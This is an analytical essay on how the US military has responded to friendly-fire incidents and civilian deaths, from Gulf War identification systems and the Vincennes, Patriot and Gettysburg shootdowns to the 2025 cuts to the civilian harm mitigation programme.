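Commanders anticipated some of the danger of friendly fire. American troops would fight beside Syrian and Egyptian units whose Soviet-built tanks resembled Iraq's, so the Army painted an inverted V on its vehicles and tied bright panels to them. It also rushed more than 15,000 infrared beacons and 7,500 handheld satellite navigation sets to the Gulf, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991).

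Many of these fixes did not suit the weapons that caused the deaths. The beacons showed up in night-vision goggles but not in the thermal sights of tanks and helicopters, and Hillman wrote that they reached most units too late. Thermal tape was of little use beyond about 1,000 metres. Hillman's division also tried medical heat packs and cans of burning charcoal. In July 1991, the Pentagon judged its identification measures "only marginally effective".

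Better options had existed before the war. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the military could have fitted tanks with radio transponders like those on warplanes but had rejected them as too expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that tanks costing millions of dollars had no compasses, because ordinary magnetic ones do not work inside a steel vehicle, and were only then getting radio navigation. The missing navigation equipment is stronger evidence of neglect than the missing transponders, because it would have helped the tanks fight as well as preventing some accidents.

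After the war, Army instructors put stray friendly vehicles into exercises so soldiers could practise holding fire, and observers at the National Training Center in California had to report every friendly-fire incident. The Army also issued a 65-minute training video and a method for scoring the risk before an operation. Hillman reported fewer incidents at the training centres by 1993, though the mix of causes had barely changed. He thought the exercises taught soldiers to spot a friendly vehicle in the wrong place but not to notice the events that had led it there.

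Stricter rules for opening fire were another option. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that in many of the Gulf War cases the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have taken longer to decide. It also warned that very strict rules could let the enemy kill more Americans than the rules saved. Setting a firing threshold involves this trade-off, but it was small in the air war because the coalition destroyed or grounded the Iraqi air force so quickly that pilots could follow very restrictive rules at little risk. No American aircraft fell to friendly fire.

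### The Battlefield Combat Identification System

The Army's main technical response was the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS), a question-and-answer device for armoured vehicles. When a gunner measured the distance to a target with the laser rangefinder, BCIS also sent an encrypted radio query towards it. If the target carried the device, it sent back an encrypted reply, and the gunner saw or heard that it was a friend. An invalid reply or no reply produced the result "unknown", according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)*.

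A target marked "unknown" could be an Iraqi tank, an ally without the device, a farmer's tractor or an American tank with a broken transponder, so the gunner had to decide as before. The system therefore became much more useful as more vehicles carried it, and equipping only a few could be risky if gunners began to treat the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

The Army wanted BCIS quickly, and Congress encouraged it. By 1993 the Army planned to spend up to $100 million on 1,520 early units, which it might have to discard if they did not fit its long-term system. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), objected. In 1995 GAO found that the Army was about to buy another 115 early units for $23.4 million, or roughly $203,000 each, although it needed only 45 for its next demonstration. Congress cut the programme's funding by $8 million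 on GAO's advice.

The Battlefield Combat Identification System worked, but the Army did not find the money to buy it in bulk. It wanted 16,414 units at a cost of $918.5 million through 2025, according to the Pentagon Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Battlefield Combat Identification System* (2001). That is about $56,000 per unit, including upkeep. The Army had committed $132.4 million to the programme by the end of fiscal year 2000 and planned to spend another $86.5 million to finish development and buy 1,169 units for a single division. It had set aside nothing for the full purchase. The Inspector General recommended that the Army stop the next phase of production until it could prove the system affordable, Inside Defense reported.

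In December 2001, the Army cancelled BCIS and 16 other programmes to pay for the Objective Force, its planned high-tech army, according to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001). The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003) put the cost of developing BCIS at $122.5 million, with no further money for the project in 2002 or 2003. The Army requested $3.5 million for 2004, mostly to move the technology into the Objective Force.

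The cancellation might have been sensible. If saving a life is worth $10 million, which is more than US regulators generally assumed at the time, and the full system would have prevented half of the friendly-fire deaths in a war like that of 1991, its benefit would have been about $175 million per war. The Army would have needed more than five such wars by 2025 to justify the expense. Preventing injuries and vehicle losses would strengthen the case for the system, as would the prospect of a much bigger war, but it probably would have prevented fewer than half of the deaths.

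The Office of Technology Assessment described a study of 18 friendly-fire cases in mock battles at the National Training Center. In half of them, the shooter only needed to know where a neighbouring friendly unit was, and in another third, where a single stray vehicle was. The remaining sixth required a device like the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS). If BCIS prevented a sixth of friendly-fire deaths, the Army would have needed about 16 wars like the Gulf War to break even.

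### What was still missing in 2001

The Pentagon had other problems that are harder to excuse. Ten years after the war, it had no overall plan for how its identification systems should work together, according to GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001). A 1994 attempt at a plan left out soldiers on foot, ships and air defence sites, and the armed services never adopted it. A 1993 agreement between the services had set up a steering committee and several other bodies, but only one office remained. That office wrote an annual action plan but had no money of its own and no authority to make the services follow it.

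The Pentagon had trouble funding even a $10 million study of the available technologies, to be led by the Army. Only the Air Force had budgeted anything for it, setting aside $2 million. The Marines declined an Army proposal to cooperate on battlefield identification, arguing that a new NATO standard made it unnecessary. The Army's own device would have needed changes to meet that standard.

These gaps mattered most where different services or countries fought side by side. BCIS focused on helping ground vehicles identify each other, so it would not have helped the British soldiers whom the A-10s attacked. GAO later recorded that the Pentagon did complete the overall plan at the end of 2003, after the Air Force contributed $10 million and the Defense Department another $1.2 million.

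The services' separate incentives can explain all of this without reference to foreigners' interests. Each service had its own budget and priorities, while a shared identification system would have benefited all of them. The cost of friendly fire was therefore partly external to each service that could have reduced it, even though the United States bore that cost in full.

### Blue Force Tracking and the 2003 war

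The Army put much more effort into letting its units see each other on a map. Blue Force Tracking, named after the colour of friendly forces on American maps, combined a rugged computer, satellite navigation and a satellite link. Each vehicle reported its position, and its computer showed the others as icons. The technology was part of a nine-year, $20 billion programme to put the Army's command systems on digital networks, which Nextgov's *Army transformation changes direction* (2003) credited with saving lives.

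Reducing friendly fire was only one purpose of that programme, so its budget is not comparable with the cost of BCIS. But the Army did class its digital command system as high priority and BCIS as lower priority, and it ended up buying the digital system. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted in 1993 that better navigation and communication would make units more effective generally, whereas an identification device would do little except prevent friendly fire.

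When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, most American vehicles still lacked the tracking equipment, which a general blamed on a shortage of time and satellite capacity. Kennedy's *Fratricide continues to plaque the battlefield* puts the number of equipped vehicles and command posts at 1,200 for Iraq and Afghanistan together, and Aviation Week's *Improvements Sought To Track Friendly Forces* gives 2,000 or more for Army vehicles.

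Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004) reported that a vehicle's own position was refreshed within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly forces could be several minutes old. The military used as many as nine tracking systems, many of which could not exchange data. A tank can travel a kilometre or more in a few minutes, so an area that looked empty on the map could still contain friendly forces. An article from AFCEA, a military communications association, said that for this reason the system was not a true friend-or-foe device, but it also reported that no equipped unit was known to have been involved in friendly fire.

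A preliminary analysis attributed roughly 13 of the 115 American battle deaths in March and April 2003 to friendly fire. That is about 11%, less than half the 1991 rate. Nextgov reported two friendly-fire deaths and Aviation Week more than 20, probably because the counts cover different services and kinds of incident.

Even if 11% is right, the tracking equipment may explain little of the improvement. The 1991 ground war lasted 100 hours and included night battles between large tank formations in open desert. The 2003 invasion was longer, with a different mix of fighting, and American aircraft worked more closely with ground troops. Patriot batteries also shot down a British jet and an American one, a kind of accident that had not happened in 1991. Both totals are small enough for one incident to change the percentage. In 1991, a single incident killed six of the 35 Americans who died from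 friendly fire.

### Did the press and the families force the issue?

Embarrassment clearly contributed to the investment. The high-technology image of the war made the deaths harder to accept, and Hillman recalled that people discussed them everywhere from newspapers to radio talk shows. *Time* ran an article called "They Didn't Have to Die". The Office of Technology Assessment began its study at the request of the House Armed Services Committee and found that the services had started their faster programme "with some prompting from Congress".

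Military leaders had reasons to act apart from publicity. They had asked for identification markers before the ground war, and the investigators whose findings tripled the count of friendly-fire deaths worked for the Pentagon. Friendly fire also makes troops hesitate and lose trust in their leaders, so commanders have reason to prevent it even without press coverage. The timing suggests that publicity made the response faster and larger but did not start it.

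Public pressure seems to have mattered more in determining who had made a mistake. On 27 February 1991, an American cavalry unit crossed a boundary, knowing friendly forces might be on the other side, and fired on Army engineers waiting beside a broken-down vehicle, killing Corporal Douglas Lance Fielder. Two Army investigators concluded that everyone had acted responsibly. An Army lawyer disagreed and recommended reprimands for three officers, but a general withdrew one and kept the other two out of the officers' permanent files.

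Two senators then asked for an outside inquiry. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) found that the investigators had missed important evidence, including an audio recording of the incident, and that some soldiers had recognised the vehicles as American before the fatal shots. Several members of the cavalry unit had received heroism awards based on misleading statements about the incident. GAO briefed Fielder's family on its findings. American soldiers and their families generally cannot sue the government over such deaths, so a senator's request was one of the few ways to reopen the case.

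The state lost a soldier, but the officers in charge faced few consequences for the mistake. If other cases ended similarly, commanders had less reason to prevent friendly fire than the national death toll would suggest.

### Drones and target recognition

Small drones change the economics of identifying friendly forces. BCIS cost about $56,000 per unit and was meant to identify tanks worth millions, but an attack drone in Ukraine can cost a few hundred dollars, and its target is often a soldier on foot. In 1991, 28 of the 35 Americans killed by friendly fire were in vehicles, which the Office of Technology Assessment found encouraging because equipment is easier to mount on a vehicle than on a person. An army that must protect individual soldiers from its own drones needs something cheap and light. A transponder would also have to avoid revealing the soldier's position to an enemy listening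 for signals.

Sharing positions has become much cheaper. Ukrainian forces use Delta, a digital battle map that runs on ordinary computers and phones, whereas the US Army needed special terminals in 2003. Jamming can still cut the connection. Some drones now use onboard software to follow a target over the last stretch of flight, so they can hit it even without a radio link. Without that link, the operator may be unable to call off the drone after learning that the target is friendly.

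A camera that flies up to its target narrows the gap between a weapon's range and the distance at which its target can be identified. Recognition software could examine a vehicle from 100 metres away, whereas a gunner in 1991 saw a blurred heat image at 2,000 metres. But Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so even perfect recognition of the model may not show which army a tank belongs to. The Office of Technology Assessment warned of this problem in 1993, as the end of the Cold War made it more likely that enemies and allies would own the same equipment. Software can look for painted markings, but mud hides them and an enemy can copy them.

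Aircraft have had friend-or-foe transponders since the Second World War, but these do not prevent every mistake, as in the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait. That case also involved two countries' forces, the situation for which American planning was weakest in 2001.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published a count of friendly-fire deaths comparable to the Pentagon's from 1991, so it is hard to know how often drones hit their own side. The armies could probably find out, because many drones send back video until the moment of impact. That video is a better record than traces of uranium, provided that somebody reviews it and reports what it shows.

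## What changed after automated air defences shot down friendly jets and an airliner?

American air defence crews have mistakenly shot down both a foreign airliner and friendly jets, so the US responses can be compared. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. If a state works harder to prevent failures that harm its own side, the three deaths in 2003 should have led to more change than the 290 in 1988.

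The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Like Patriot, Aegis has an automatic mode that its crew supervises. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* reports that at least 30 countries have such defences. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes this supervised operation from semi-autonomous operation, in which the machine waits for a person's approval. On the Vincennes and in the Tornado case, a person gave the order to fire. Automation mattered mainly because of the crews' beliefs about the system and the conclusions it led them to.

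### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Iran Air 655 took off 27 minutes late on a short flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The Vincennes was about 87 kilometres away and was firing on Iranian gunboats, which had earlier shot at its helicopter.

The ship's radar worked well. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry team reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air route and answering the ship's queries with a civilian transponder code. It was at about 13,000 feet and still climbing when the captain fired.

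Aegis tracks aircraft without identifying their type, so it did not classify the airliner as a fighter. One sailor labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, and others decided it was an F-14.

The F-14 label came from a mistake with identification friend or foe (IFF), the system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads its coded reply. A sailor selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for about 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the area his IFF display covered stayed over the airport until he moved it by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, with the weather carrying its signal unusually far. The crew associated the code they received with Iranian F-14s.

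In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously bends the evidence to fit. Fogarty thought the sailor might also have read out distances that others took for altitudes. The officer advising the captain passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

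The crew had other chances to recognise the airliner. One officer said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in another time zone, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but they did not make clear which aircraft they meant, and the pilots were probably too busy to monitor the emergency channel. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

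The Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, can also be defended. He had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, during which one of his guns jammed and the ship turned so sharply that loose equipment fell off the desks. He had held fire when the aircraft was 37 kilometres away, the distance at which he had said he would engage. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners.

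### What the 1988 inquiry recommended

Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. But he found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy, and he said Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility. The general in charge of the region issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

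The government at least corrected the facts quickly. Crowe had initially told reporters that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's report, which the Pentagon approved less than seven weeks after the shootdown, contradicted him (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

The rules for opening fire show a clearer difference between self-borne and externalized costs. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, which did not defend itself, and killed 37 American sailors. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. After a US ship shot down Iran Air 655, which was no threat, and killed mostly Iranians, Fogarty recommended no change to the rules. Changing the rules only after the Stark attack is what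 one would expect from a state that sets its firing threshold by its own losses. But Iran was still attacking ships in the Gulf, and a captain who waited too long could have lost hundreds of sailors, so keeping the rules might have been right even for a state that counted every death equally.

The Navy had also neglected some simple precautions. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week, but commanders did not send their ships airline timetables until 28 June, five days before the shootdown. They had already had a warning on 8 June, when the frigate USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight to turn, which put it on a near-collision course with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. Fogarty found that the ships still had too little information on civilian flights and too few radios for listening to air traffic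 control.

Fogarty's technical recommendations addressed the crew's mistakes. He said the Navy should consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft automatically. It should also practise with target drones that imitated airliners, and study how stress affects crews. In the 1990s the Navy funded a long research programme on decision-making under stress, known as TADMUS. Fogarty also wanted airliners to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf. Iran Air 655 had been cleared only to 14,000 feet for its short trip, so airlines would have paid for some of the protection through longer flights and extra fuel.

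### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the Patriot cases, the software itself misidentified the aircraft. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

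The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found many contributing causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

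The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article, noted that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other jet's IFF was working. A crew that could see the whole air picture would probably have overridden the software.

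On 2 April, Patriots shot down an F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The military found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but did not publish the details, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed to the error.

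The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. It pointed out that the Patriots had faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights. With so few missiles among so many aircraft, a system that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still fire a large share of its shots by mistake. The Patriots engaged the nine missiles and the two jets, so about 18% of these 11 targets were friendly. The Army had designed the largely automatic operating procedures for heavy missile attacks that never came.

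This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which predicts that a state will demand more certainty before firing when its own pilots are overhead, because it bears the loss if one is shot down. Many coalition aircraft were flying in 2003, but the Army still used broad criteria and taught crews to trust them. It seems to have planned for a different war, and bearing the losses did not lead it to correct the mistake in time.

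### What the deaths of 2003 changed

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and better data-sharing between air defences. SpaceNews, reporting the findings, stressed that the Pentagon had more to do nearly two years after the deaths.

The board had the most trouble explaining the failure of Mode 4, the encrypted IFF system. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". The victims of a Mode 4 failure were always likely to be American or allied, so the hypothesis would predict a quick repair.

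Some longer-term improvements depended on MEADS, a system the United States was developing with European firms and expected to replace Patriot by about 2015. The board warned that the transition would be difficult and wanted the Army to keep Patriot in good condition in the meantime. The United States decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS, and Patriot remained in service.

The Royal Air Force decided to modify the Tornado's IFF so that every kind of failure would trigger a warning, and to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was making these changes. A press report copied in the AI Incident Database described steps to fit every Tornado with a new IFF system. Britain, which had lost the aircraft, therefore paid for part of the prevention, much as airlines would have under Fogarty's plan.

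Nobody appears to have faced formal punishment. The US inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found no negligence (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death and decided not to discipline anyone (Ricks, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

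### The Gettysburg shoots at two jets

The crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar error on 22 December 2024 while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. They mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. Both aviators ejected and survived. The crew then fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

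The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing beforehand, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the strike group had left the faults essentially unaddressed for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link with aircraft kept dropping out, a radar plane overhead had radar trouble, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage so a helicopter could land. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group it was supposed to defend.

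The repairs came faster than after 2003. Within weeks, the Navy's second-highest officer, Admiral Jim Kilby, promised to apply the lessons, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults and had started 15 training initiatives. It also found that the IFF software problem affected other kinds of ship. The shootdown was not the only reason for the spending. More than 30 American warships fighting in the region had turned up other Aegis faults, and better software also protects the ships themselves from missiles.

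### Comparing the aftermaths

| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290, mostly Iranian civilians | 2 British, 1 American | None |
| Time until official findings | 7 weeks | 14 months for the Tornado, 20 for the F/A-18 | Almost a year |
| Main faults found | Crew misreported correct data | Broad software criteria, failed IFF, too much trust in automation | Captain's decision, failing IFF and data link, too little joint training |
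| Main remedies | Better displays and training, higher airliner routes | More operator control, better IFF and data-sharing | Software repairs, retraining |
| Announced cost of fixes | None in the inquiry | None in the inquiries | More than $55 million |
| Discipline | Letter of censure, withdrawn | None | Undisclosed action |

The inquiries into American and allied deaths took much longer than the one into Iranian deaths. The destroyed airliner attracted worldwide attention and a quick report could help to settle the matter, so the difference does not show that the Pentagon cared more about the Iranians. Slow inquiries are also common when the cost is entirely self-borne. A British inquiry into one British tank firing on another in 2003 took 28 months, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

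The inquiries of 1988 and 2024 judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, and found that he had acted prudently. The later inquiry considered all the information available to the Gettysburg's captain and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". Rogers would probably have done badly by that standard, because his ship's computers held the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code throughout.

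A state might be more forgiving when the dead are foreigners. The United States also had a legal reason to be careful in 1988, since admitting negligence could have strengthened the compensation claim Iran later brought. But the Patriot crews received similar leniency after killing an American and two British airmen. With so few cases, the stricter judgment in 2024 could just as easily reflect 36 years of changes in Navy practice.

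The kind of fault also differed. If sailors misread a correct display, the obvious remedy is a clearer display and better training, whereas if software wrongly labels a jet as a missile, the remedy is to change the software and let people overrule it. The 2003 inquiries therefore had more reason to recommend limits on automation, regardless of who had died. One might even conclude from the Vincennes case alone that crews should trust their machines more.

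British deaths complicate the comparison further because the United States needed Britain in the war and so took some account of its ally's losses. The Defense Science Board reviewed the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns together and recommended the same fixes for both, so its report cannot show whether American deaths carried more weight than British ones.

The cases weaken the claim that a state fixes failures that harm it. The United States had not solved known problems with Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) before 2003, and a strike group sailed with faulty IFF two decades later. The cases give some support to a narrower claim, that a state changes its firing rules more readily after its own losses than after harm to others. The United States loosened its rules after the attack on the Stark but did not tighten them after it destroyed the airliner. However, this comparison depends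 on two incidents during one conflict.

### Losses in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran has brought more losses to friendly fire, but neither known incident appears to have been an automated battery's mistake. A single Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down all three F-15Es lost to Kuwaiti fire in March. The costs of such an error can continue after the crew are safe. CBS News reported in *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) that one of the pilots returned to combat and was shot down again about a month later by an Iranian missile.

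On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. The investigation is still open, and it is not clear whether anything hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

The Pentagon then announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term covers attacks by friendly units on American or allied forces, so it would not apply to shooting down an airliner carrying foreign civilians.

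## How much effort goes into preventing harm to foreign civilians?

If the hypothesis is right, we would expect armies to try less hard to avoid killing foreign civilians than to avoid killing their own troops. The fullest evidence comes from the United States, because after 2022 it built a programme to reduce civilian deaths and in 2025 it cut about 90% of the programme's staff. In February 2026, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

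### How an army tries to avoid killing civilians

*Civilian harm mitigation* means the staff, data, planning and investigation that an army uses to reduce civilian deaths and respond to them. The law of war already requires armies to take feasible precautions. Mitigation is the practical work of finding out where the danger to civilians lies, and it has five main steps:

1. Before an attack, analysts map where civilians live, work and gather, and update the map as people move.
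2. Targeting staff check that each target is still what the records say it is.
3. A *red team*, a group whose job is to challenge the plan, looks for innocent explanations of the evidence.
4. After a strike, investigators compare reports of civilian deaths with the army's own footage and records.
5. The army changes its training, data and procedures to prevent a repeat.

A strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows why the red team matters. American drone operators followed an aid worker's car for hours and mistook his errands for preparations to bomb the city's airport. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, and recommended assigning someone on the strike team to question the team's conclusions.

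### When software suggests the targets

All five steps still apply when software proposes the targets, but there is less time for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's decision-support software, helped the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. Nobody can study a neighbourhood that quickly, so the checks have to happen earlier, while staff are drawing up the target lists.

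The 2025 cuts reduced the civilian-protection team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, from 16 people to one. If a careful check takes one person an hour, a team of 16 could check 1,000 targets in about a week and a half, while one person would need about six months.

Software also makes its own mistakes. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved so much since then that these figures are probably a poor guide to the current system. They also measure only how well the software recognises objects in images, and a system that recognises every building can still rely on an old record of what the building is for.

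A program could also compare every proposed target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person, an idea some targeting experts support. An army investigating a strike would need a log of what the software recommended, which data it used and what the person who approved the strike could see. Without one, investigators could not tell a software fault from a careless approval.

### What the United States built

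Both parties contributed to the American programme. Congress passed a law in 2018 requiring the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of policy on civilian casualties, and work on a department-wide policy began under the first Trump administration, according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in war. In August 2022, the Biden administration published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions that the military was supposed to complete by the end of September 2025. Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff, collect data and advise commanders.

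The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the military had made progress by February 2025. It had written a department-wide policy, updated its manuals, hired specialists and reopened an Army school for red teams. Five of the ten regional and specialised commands had drafted their own policies.

But the programme had serious problems before anyone cut it. Fourteen offices had trouble hiring qualified people. The committee in charge did not name an office responsible for each action until December 2024, less than a year before the deadline. The programme's planned database of civilian harm was due to open in October 2025, but testers had found it unusable. The Joint Staff, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, had not set a standard for how certain commanders had to be that they had identified a target correctly before firing. Each command could still set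 its own. The Joint Staff replied that the plan did not require it to set a standard.

It is also unclear how many lives the programme saved. GAO recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measure the results, but the Pentagon refused.

The whole effort cost about $80 million a year, including $7 million for the centre, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). That is about 0.01% of the US defence budget, but it is not obviously small compared with spending on preventing friendly fire. The Army committed $132 million to its BCIS identification device over most of a decade, which is less per year even after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because BCIS was only one of many measures against friendly fire, but the United States made a substantial effort to protect foreign civilians for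 two or three years.

### The commanders' poll

Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the heads of the military's commands whether to cut 65% of the staff of its programme for preventing civilian harm, keep only a small office in Washington, or eliminate the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut. The commanders responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme. Nobody chose elimination, ProPublica reported.

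The commanders who gave those nine answers may not have wanted a cut, because Hegseth had not offered to leave the programme unchanged. Central Command argued for keeping all 16 members of its team and said it needed at least nine. Its leaders warned that cutting the team would make American strikes less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

This reason matters for the hypothesis because it describes a self-borne cost. Officials told the Inspector General that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions, takes staff away from their work and puts missions at risk. If they were right, the programme protected the army's interests as well as foreign civilians, and even a state that cared only about itself had some reason to keep it. The commanders may have chosen the argument to suit their audience, since Hegseth had made "lethality" his priority. They also had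 an ordinary interest in keeping their staff. But their own operations would have suffered if the programme slowed them down, and they still wanted it.

The Army was the exception. It housed the centre and had been paying for the database, and in February 2025 its acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. The other services and the regional commands received much of the benefit. In the 1990s, battlefield identification suffered from a similar split between who paid and who benefited.

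### The cuts and the staff figures

Hegseth had still not formally announced a decision by April 2026, but the programme shrank anyway. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to drop the requirement for a centre, and in its next budget it proposed cutting most of the money for the staff. One command had already shed most of its people and duties by March 2025. An official at another command told the Inspector General that it did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped funding the database and the red-team instructors.

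Press reports give several different staff figures, mostly because they describe different parts of the programme.

| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All commands and offices | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 |

The first row amounts to a cut of nearly 90%, which matches earlier reports. Some accounts put Central Command's original team at 10 instead of 16. Hiring was slow, so 16 may have been the number of posts and 10 the number of people in them, but the Pentagon has not published a breakdown. In every account, the team shrank to one person.

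The centre also began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Such an assistant could help nine people read many more reports, but it would be less useful without good records to search, and the centre had scrapped its database. Defence officials also told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike, a restriction that an assistant could not lift.

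### The case for the cuts

Hegseth argued that the military had become too cautious. In a speech to hundreds of generals and admirals, he promised an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The serious version of this argument is that if troops hesitate or commanders wait for another opinion, the enemy may escape and kill Americans later, and a longer war may also kill more civilians. That would justify a lower threshold for firing.

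The administration also had legal and practical arguments. Military lawyers and targeting staff already have to apply the law of war. The Joint Staff told the Inspector General that the Pentagon complied with federal law on civilian harm and that the action plan was meant to expand and strengthen existing efforts. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the centre was still operating with full-time staff, as the law required, and that its work should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Inspector General was not persuaded and listed the matter as unresolved. After more than two years, the programme's database was late and it had no way to measure success.

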